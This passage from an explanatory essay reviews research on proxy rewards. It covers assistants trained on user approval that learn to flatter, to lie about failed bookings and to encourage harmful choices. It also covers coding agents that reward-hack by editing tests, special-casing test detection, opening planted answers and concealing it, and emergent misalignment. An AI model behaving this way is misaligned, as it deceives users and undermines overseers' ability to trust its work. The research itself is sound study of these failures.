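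As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward was the cause, though evaluators had only three minutes to judge a long passage, and the study did not test more capable evaluators. The result is also dated, because the models had 7 billion parameters and today's systems are much more capable. Greater capability helps a model both give correct answers and defend wrong ones.

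### Rewarding what users like

Paid evaluators are usually strangers to the model, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many of them share, but users tell it about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings become the reward. They used language models to play the users and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained chat model, over repeated rounds of feedback.

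In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. In another setting, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to an assistant that encouraged them. Here the users knew exactly what the assistant had said. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in both settings.

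The researchers built these users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would do so. That number is less important given a further experiment, in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad behavior. The assistant learned to recognize these users from what it knew about them and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It then scored the same as before training on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests don't contain such users. Real transcripts would be more revealing, because someone who reads 100 random conversations has an 87% chance of coming across at least one user from a group of 2%.

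When the trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. But if it does here, the model described its aim in nearly the words its designers would have used while giving advice that harmed users.

A milder case followed in a real product within a year. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based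 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI has published no experiment that isolates the thumbs signal, so how much it contributed is uncertain. OpenAI's account is more informative about why the tests before release did not stop the update. The company had tried the update on a small group of users and measured their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. All of these measure approval, so they could not reveal a gap between approval and benefit. Other evaluations also looked good, but none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI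 released it because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

### What sycophancy does to people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than human advisers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

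In one of their two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Some talked to a version about as sycophantic as commercial models, others to a version modified not to be. On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. If repairing the relationship would have been good for them, people preferred the version that benefited them less.

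Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring result. Their 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of economic task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. In tasks with a correct answer, the AI made people more accurate. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the AI to drive people further apart.

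Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI. A flattering adviser can still give people useful information, and a more honest one might help them more. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the AI to be extra sycophantic, it brought people's choices closer together, but less than the ordinary version did.

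Their participants found this extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to contradict the ratings Cheng and colleagues collected. But this AI was far more sycophantic than commercial models, while the sycophantic version in the earlier study only matched them. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level of validation that users like best, though the two studies' tasks differed too much to be sure. If they are right, training for approval would not increase flattery without limit, but it could still make flattery harder to notice.

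Some sycophancy scores are hard to interpret because agreement is often appropriate. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a test meant not to penalize empathy, points out that ELEPHANT, a common benchmark for social sycophancy, counts warmth as sycophantic even when the situation calls for it, so a model could get the best score by being cold to everyone. The SycEval benchmark records whether a model changes its answer when a user objects, but nine of 40 checked answers that it had marked as sycophantic were valid corrections. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, cites evidence that models also score quite differently depending on whether the user asks a question or makes an assertion.

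### Where the flattery comes from

A common explanation for sycophancy is that human evaluators prefer agreeable answers and models are trained on their preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published a version after every stage of training. These models first learn to predict general text, then to imitate example answers, and then learn from preferences between answers. On all three benchmarks, the models' sycophancy scores just before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 79.6% to 81.8% during preference training and then to 93.5% during a later stage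 that used automatically checkable rewards.

Two of the benchmarks, ELEPHANT and SycEval, have the weaknesses just described, but the pattern also holds on the third, where models have to take a side after the user has stated a view.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how strongly each answer in three large collections of human preference comparisons validated the user. In a collection from the AI company Anthropic, people preferred the more validating answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on chatbot answers, and 1.5 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The gap was often largest where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena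 voters favored the more validating answer by 23.4 points.

So the average evaluator does not strongly favor flattery. This offers only limited reassurance, because strong optimization finds the cases where the reward is wrong, as it did with proxy B. The preference training that Yang and colleagues studied used fixed collections of comparisons. In the GPT-4o update and the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model kept producing new answers during training and was rewarded for those that scored well, which gave it more opportunity to find answers that an evaluator wrongly rewards.

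These findings also limit what anyone can infer from a sycophantic answer. A model may flatter people because it imitates flattering text, without any goal of winning approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, with no further training.

### Approval as a deliberate target

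Some researchers want AI systems to aim for approval. In the 2010s, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*. *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that takes the action its human operator would rate highest upon reflection. *Approval directed agents* contrasts this with goal-directed machines, which might shape the future as much as people do if they were as smart as people. An approval-directed agent has no goal of its own for the future. It would not lie to its operator, because the operator would not want it to. The operator judges one action at a time, and so doesn't have to specify in advance what a good future looks like.

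Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains the researcher Abram Demski's reply to the worry that such an agent would manipulate the operator into approving. An agent that seeks a high future rating has a reason to brainwash the person who will give it. An approval-directed agent instead applies the operator's present judgment to each plan before acting on it. The operator, who has not been brainwashed, would hate the plan "brainwash the operator", so the agent rejects it. Similarly, an approval-directed roofer asks himself what the homeowner would say if she knew he was about to crop the bad corner out of the photograph.

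Demski also identifies two problems. The first is that an AI considers far too many plans for a person to inspect, so it needs a learned substitute for the operator's judgment. The substitute will sometimes be wrong, and a powerful search may find exactly the plans it misjudges. The second is that an AI inventing a new technology will consider plans the operator can't understand, so neither the operator nor a faithful imitation of the operator can tell whether they are good.

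Byrnes argues that human pride works similarly. Someone who admires an honest friend and takes pride in his own honesty would love the friend's approval, but would not want to get it by faking honesty. Even the thought of faking it feels bad, because he imagines what the friend would think. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes this to a brain mechanism he calls Approval Reward, which makes people feel good when others approve of them or when they imagine that others would. He contrasts it with a reward button that someone secretly presses whenever a robot follows the rules. In his view, the button would teach the robot to want to be noticed following the rules, because it responds only to visible behavior, while Approval Reward also responds to thoughts and plans.

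If this is right, an intelligent mind can care about approval without wanting to fake it. But the mechanism is a hypothesis about the brain, and plenty of people deceive those they admire. Byrnes does not offer the analogy as a plan for building safe AI, and he writes that nobody knows how to build the mechanism into an AI trained by reinforcement learning. Language models show some of the same behavior because they imitate people, but he takes no position on whether this will last as they become more powerful.

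In the comments on the 2026 essay, one reader objects that nothing corrects imagined approval if it drifts from what is good, whereas an admired person who is alive can at least complain. Another reader wonders what would happen if an AI came to care about the approval of its own copies instead of people's. Both comments concern whose approval the system imagines, which the argument about brainwashing leaves open.

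### Helping the evaluator

If evaluators err because they miss things, developers can give them help. Wen and colleagues list several methods from the literature: breaking a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, having a model criticize the output, and letting two models debate it. They add that most of these studies had not tested whether the help works against subtle, misleading errors.

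In a simpler approach, Williams and colleagues had a second language model read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, even if the user had liked them. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to recognize as harmful. They also mixed in ordinary safety training data. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it barely changed the assistant's behavior, but it improved the scores on public tests, so the assistant looked safer than it was.

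An AI evaluator can also introduce errors. Developers often ask a model to grade answers for qualities such as empathy or supportiveness, and the model may favor agreement instead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values likely to have this effect and used them to train a small model. After 1,000 steps, grading instructions that emphasized the values led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the experiment shows that this effect can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

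### Asking after the outcome

Another remedy is to let evaluators see what an answer leads to before they rate it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. It defines true utility as 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks a feature they need. Otherwise, utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

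They distinguish a *foresight value*, which an evaluator estimates right after the conversation, from a *hindsight value*. In simplified notation, these are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(z)}[U(s,z)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s,z)]$$

where $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ is the state of the world and $U(s,z)$ is how well things then turn out for the customer. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over possible states of the world. For foresight, these come from the customer's own beliefs $b(z)$. For hindsight, they come from a simulation $P$ that has no access to the conversation.

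Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The assistant says that one of the shop's televisions has it, and the customer is 90% sure of this. If that television would also be the cheapest suitable product, the foresight value of buying it is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$. The hindsight value is −1. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, and both values are 0. Immediate feedback therefore rewards the lie, while hindsight feedback rewards the truth. The assistant can influence the hindsight value only by changing what the customer does.

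The researchers trained two small language models with simulated customers and evaluators. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, ending below zero in one of the shopping experiments. They also had 200 people shop with assistants trained in the two ways. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after the buyers had learned whether the product met their needs.

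| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return or keep the product | 64% | 23% |

The ratings right after the decision were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the assistant that served people better.

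A shop is a favorable case for hindsight because the product either has the feature or doesn't, the customer finds out at once, and the assistant can't influence the answer. But participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone whom an assistant wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never learn of the mistake. The booking assistant did discourage people once a filter had blocked its lies.

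Waiting for the outcome can also backfire if the harm comes later than the feedback. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the assistant more highly, so the assistant learned to leave out the risks. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but a smoker can be happier with the advice after a week than after thirty years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that modeling long-term, multi-stage consequences would require more elaborate simulations than theirs.

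## Passing tests in place of correct code

Developers can evaluate code with automatic tests, which flattery cannot influence. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Developers often train coding agents by rewarding code that passes, because running tests takes few resources and requires no human judgment. They want correct code, meaning code that meets the specification on every input. Passing the tests is a proxy for correctness that covers only the inputs somebody thought to test.

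### One function, three programs

Suppose a programmer wants a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but century years also have to be divisible by 400. She writes three tests: 2023 is not a leap year, while 2024 and 2000 are.

Three different programs pass her tests. A correct program applies the whole leap-year rule. A memorizing program answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024, which it has on a list, and "no" for every other year. A shortcut program checks only whether the year is divisible by 4.

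| Test | Correct program | Memorizing program | Shortcut program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 is not a leap year | passes | passes | passes |
| 2024 is a leap year | passes | passes | passes |
| 2000 is a leap year | passes | passes | passes |
| 2028 is a leap year | passes | fails | passes |
| 2100 is not a leap year | passes | passes | fails |
| 2100 is a leap year (faulty test) | fails | fails | passes |

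No single correct test catches both wrong programs, because the memorizing program is wrong only on leap years and the shortcut program is wrong only on other years. For the years 2000 to 2399, the three original tests fix three answers and leave 397 open, so only one of the $2^{397}$ functions that pass them is correct.

Over those 400 years, the memorizing program is wrong 95 times and the shortcut program three times. Testing a dozen randomly chosen years would very probably expose the memorizing program, but a 95% chance of exposing the shortcut requires testing about 400. How much the shortcut's errors matter depends on where people use it. A hotel's booking system could run on it for decades without a mistake, while a program that calculates very long leases could get a date wrong today.

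In the example, passing the tests differs from being correct in three ways. The original tests are too weak, so wrong programs can pass them. The correct program fails the faulty test in the last row. Finally, an agent that can read the tests can add any year they check to the memorizing program's list, and if it can also edit the tests, it can change the expected answers.

These gaps affect training differently. Weak tests give right and wrong programs the same reward, much as CoinRun rewarded "reach the coin" and "move right" equally. A faulty test gives the wrong program a higher reward, like a human evaluator who marks down an honest answer. An agent with access to the tests can collect the reward without solving the problem. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

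### Wrong code that passes

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it, then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. Most of these come from the developers, who wrote them to check one fix, not to catch every incorrect fix.

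Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for these tasks. They had a language model write tests for the code that each fix affects. Then they had it invent plausible but wrong fixes and write more tests to catch the ones that still passed. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

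One task required code that sends a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed it even though they would fail if the password were a number. In this respect, they resemble the shortcut program.

Stronger tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected theirs by hand and found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details of the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before counting the 2,184 patches. If they leave the 53 tasks out instead, the tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%. An earlier study, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), checked a sample of suspicious patches by hand and estimated that 11% of passing patches were wrong.

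Human reviewers are even stricter. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of these projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the human fixes the projects had adopted. Many of their objections were about style, not correctness. The agents also could not revise their work after feedback, as human developers usually can.

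Yu and colleagues suspect that rewarding agents for passing tests teaches them shallow solutions. Their results fit this, but agents trying to write correct code would also make mistakes, and weak tests would miss some of them. Since the agents never saw the tests, a wrong patch that passed is little evidence of what the agent was aiming for.

### Correct code that fails

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for overly strict tests by auditing 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organization, had estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed.

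In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced one way of writing the code. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

METR's maintainers came across this problem less often. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. This is consistent with the audit, because OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, and a patch that fails such a test may still be wrong. METR's sample was also small, and OpenAI had deliberately picked tasks that a model often failed.

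An agent can still pass an overly strict test if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. Success on such a task is better evidence of memorization than of programming skill.

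OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The engineers named weak tests as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks. Yu and colleagues found weak tests far more often. On a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, their stronger tests lowered agents' scores by 16 points on average, about as much as on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues probably found more weak tests because they searched for wrong solutions that would pass, while OpenAI's reviewers judged the tests mostly by reading them and looking at existing attempts.

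### Tasks that no honest program can pass

Weak and faulty tests make it hard to tell cheating from ordinary error. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solves this problem with tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification. The researchers made two versions of each of 349 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 103 harder puzzles from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. One version changes an expected value, like the faulty leap-year test, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that neither the original fix nor the unchanged code could pass.

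The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to modify them, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the specification. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with a contradiction, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench puzzles with a changed value.

Some agents edited the tests. Others left the tests unchanged but wrote code that behaved differently when it detected a test, so preventing edits stopped only part of the cheating. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents then also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Hidden tests would catch the memorizing program but not necessarily the shortcut program, which can pass a test without access to it.

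Language models that read the transcripts caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the agent said it was keeping the old behavior for "backward compatibility", and the monitoring model accepted this. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Newer models still do this. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and all four cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. But on EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same models cheated at most 2% of the time.

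Roth and colleagues also built their own test from 89 solvable tasks. They placed a folder with the reference solution and the tests where the agent could find it, and automatically recorded whether the agent opened those files. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 opened them most often, although it had cheated least on ImpossibleBench. A cheating rate therefore depends on the task and instructions as well as the model, so a model's rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rate on another.

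### One model, three measurements

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

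The time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. The largest comes from counting every pass as a completed task, even when the model cheated. If those cases are counted as failures instead, the result is the smallest number, but nobody knows how the model would have done if it had worked honestly. Because of the cheating, the people who have to decide whether the model is safe to release can't tell how capable it is.

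### What different instructions do

These results from three studies show that small changes in wording can have large effects. The last row comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, in which Vaid (2026) gave agents ImpossibleBench puzzles and explicitly forbade them to get around the tests.

| Model and task | Change in the instructions | Cheating before and after |
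|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contradictory LiveCodeBench puzzles | From loose wording to "stop and explain" | 92%, 1% |
| o3, same puzzles | Same change | over 85%, 33% |
| GPT-5, contradictory SWE-bench tasks | From loose to strict wording | 66%, 54% |
| GPT-5, same tasks | Adds a way to end the task and alert a human | 54%, 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, planted solutions | Adds a general warning against unintended solutions | 34.5%, 15.9% |
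| GPT-5.6 Sol, planted solutions | From no warning to a ban on opening solution or test files | 34.5%, 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, planted solutions | Adds a general warning against unintended solutions | 47.7%, 59.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, LiveCodeBench puzzles with a faulty test | Adds a sentence that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 6%, 44% |

Giving agents the option to stop when a task is impossible was especially effective for the OpenAI models but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Without that option, an agent on an impossible task keeps receiving reports of failed tests and has no approved way to finish.

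Like Gemini under a general warning, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked more on some tasks when told not to. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on Claude models, reports that an instruction against hacking raised the model's rate from 24.0% to 31.6% on impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, but lowered it from 45.0% to 37.5% on impossible coding problems. A warning that mentions a loophole may draw attention to it, though neither result shows that this caused an increase.

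Developers also can't rely on the most specific instructions. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic case, because developers can forbid a particular shortcut only if they already know about it.

### A goal, a habit or a misunderstanding

What an agent learned predicts its later behavior better than its cheating rate does. If it misunderstood what people wanted, clearer instructions will fix the problem. If it picked up a habit of cheating in training, it will cheat again on tasks that resemble the ones it trained on. If its goal is to pass the tests, greater ability will help it find new ways to pass them without writing correct code.

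Some of the behavior looks like misunderstanding. Programmers normally treat tests as part of the specification, so an agent may conclude that a surprising test shows what the user really wants. GPT-5's drop from 92% to 1% fits this explanation, as does Claude Opus 5's conduct on one of the tasks with a planted solution. Its instructions did not forbid opening the folder, and the note in the folder, as Roth and colleagues print it, described the files' purpose but contained no instruction to stay away. Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

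But misunderstanding can't explain the cheating that remains under clear instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the planted files in 16.3% of tasks after being told not to read the folder containing them. Given the same instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it might be allowed to run the files because the instruction only prohibited reading them. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehavior, which an agent has little reason to do if it believes it is following instructions. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, and some also saw a note that the test was faulty. The note reduced the rate at which GPT-4.1 copied the cheat from 86% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna from 95% to 81%.

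In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models hard tasks in an environment from which he had removed every trace of the answer, and nearly all of them searched for it anyway. He argues that they did so out of habit, having learned the shortcut in training environments that accidentally contained the answers. This is plausible, but he did not examine how the models were trained, and an agent whose goal was to pass by any means would also search, since it couldn't know that the answer had been removed.

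Better evidence for something like a habit comes from Vaid's other experiments, in which the models' weights never changed. When GPT-5.6 Luna saw a teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, it still copied the cheat in 59 of 172 cases. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to imitate a rejected solution. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on the next problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% for agents whose predecessors had seen no cheat. The tendency depended mostly on what was in the conversation, whereas a stable goal should have shown up in the fresh agent too.

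The evidence from when models cheat is mixed. Gui found that models usually began with an honest attempt and searched for the answer once they got stuck. In Roth and colleagues' tests, half of the agents that opened the planted files did so in the first quarter of the run, though those files were easy to stumble upon. Both studies found more cheating on harder tasks, but Zhong and colleagues found more on easier ones in ImpossibleBench. This may be because a planted answer saves the most work on a hard task, while cheating on ImpossibleBench often requires understanding the code first.

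A simple wish to pass the tests doesn't explain GPT-5's behavior well, because the model gave up on passing in 99% of the puzzles once its instructions told it to stop. A wish for acceptance explains the behavior better. An agent with that goal would stop when it expects people to approve of stopping, and would cheat when it expects the cheat to be accepted. On most tasks, it would be indistinguishable from an agent that follows instructions for their own sake.

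The two differ when the instructions forbid a cheat that an automatic check will accept. Vaid's last row in the table is such a case. GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 30 of 68 runs when the instructions included a sentence saying the cheat would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 runs without that sentence. Vaid reads the sentence as a form of permission, which would make this another misunderstanding. Yet the same instructions explicitly banned the cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the ban, reporting the faulty test in all 84 runs even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

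## Distance measured in weights and internal concepts

The transcripts of cheating agents fit several explanations, because a goal, a habit and a misunderstanding can all produce the same behavior. Developers can also examine the numbers inside a model. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from the weights and a particular input. Developers can use either to calculate exact distances between models, but they need further evidence to connect such a distance to a difference in goals.

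### Identical networks that are far apart

The simplest measure treats each model as one long list of weights, $\theta$ and $\theta_0$, and takes the straight-line distance between them:

$$\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

A small example network has one input $x$ and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The network outputs the sum of the two units' values. Unit A has incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3, and unit B has incoming weight 5 and outgoing weight −1. For positive $x$, the output is $6x - 5x = x$.

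Swapping the two units changes the list of weights from (2, 5, 3, −1) to (5, 2, −1, 3), a distance of $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.1. The output stays the same for every input, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. A network with all weights at zero is closer to the original, at a distance of 6.2, although it always outputs zero. Changing unit B's outgoing weight from −1 to −1.4 moves the network by only 0.4, but the output for positive $x$ changes from $x$ to $6x - 7x = -x$.

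The units in a layer with 1,000 hidden units can be arranged in $1000!$ different orders without changing the model's behavior. Weight distance between two separately trained models is therefore almost meaningless unless someone first matches up their units. Comparing a model with a later version of itself largely avoids this problem, because both versions start with their units in the same order. But a small edit to the weights can still change behavior widely.

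### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that in this experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

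Presenting the same flawed code as material for a security course removed most of the effect. This suggests that the broad change came from what the examples implied about their author's intentions rather than from the code itself. However, Nadaf did not see this contrast in the answers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, which were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version.

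In a 2025 follow-up, Turner and colleagues showed that a very restricted change to the weights is enough to produce the effect. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 1, the thin matrices are a single column and a single row, so a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix gets 10,240 adjustable numbers instead of 26 million. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice.

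Training that adjusts few numbers can still move a model's weights a long way, because those numbers can be large. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied both how many numbers training could adjust and how far the weights moved. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code and asked it the eight questions. Broad misalignment fell as training could adjust more numbers. The share of misaligned answers was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and about 0.3% when training could adjust every weight.

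Drake and Eberstadt argue that a tightly restricted update lacks the capacity to learn a separate skill for writing insecure code, so training relies on a general tendency toward misbehavior that the model already has. This can't be a general rule about rank, because two smaller models from the same family didn't show the pattern, and training on bad medical advice made 22% of answers misaligned even when it could adjust every weight.

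They also penalized distance from the starting weights $\theta_0$ directly, by adding $\lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$ to the training loss. As they raised $\lambda$, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, while broad misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%. Since broad misalignment was near zero to begin with, this test can't show whether staying close to the starting weights would have prevented it.

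The direction of the weight changes is not a reliable sign either. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition in the adapter's weights during training. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn when they first trained a model on risky advice. They saw none when they then trained the same model on safe advice, even though its behavior changed quickly. That quick recovery also depended on answer length, a superficial feature of the data. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

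### Three ways to compare activations

Activations are more promising than weights because they depend on the input, so researchers can examine what a model computes when a text involves a concept such as deception or happiness.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. It learns from activations labeled, for example, "harmful answer" or "harmless answer", and finds a weighted sum that predicts the label for new activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model may not act on that information.

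Drake and Eberstadt tested a version of their model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. A classifier could tell its misaligned answers from its aligned ones by their activations. Given a random answer of each kind, the classifier identified the misaligned one about 89% of the time. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations toward the misaligned side, its text mostly became incoherent instead of harmful. Researchers also have to decide in advance what a probe should detect. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) notes that a linear probe can classify whether a model has a misaligned objective but can't show what that objective is.

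*Similarity indices* compare two whole sets of activations. A common one is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers give both models the same inputs and record the activations in two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per input and one column per unit. After subtracting each column's average, they calculate

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top} X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

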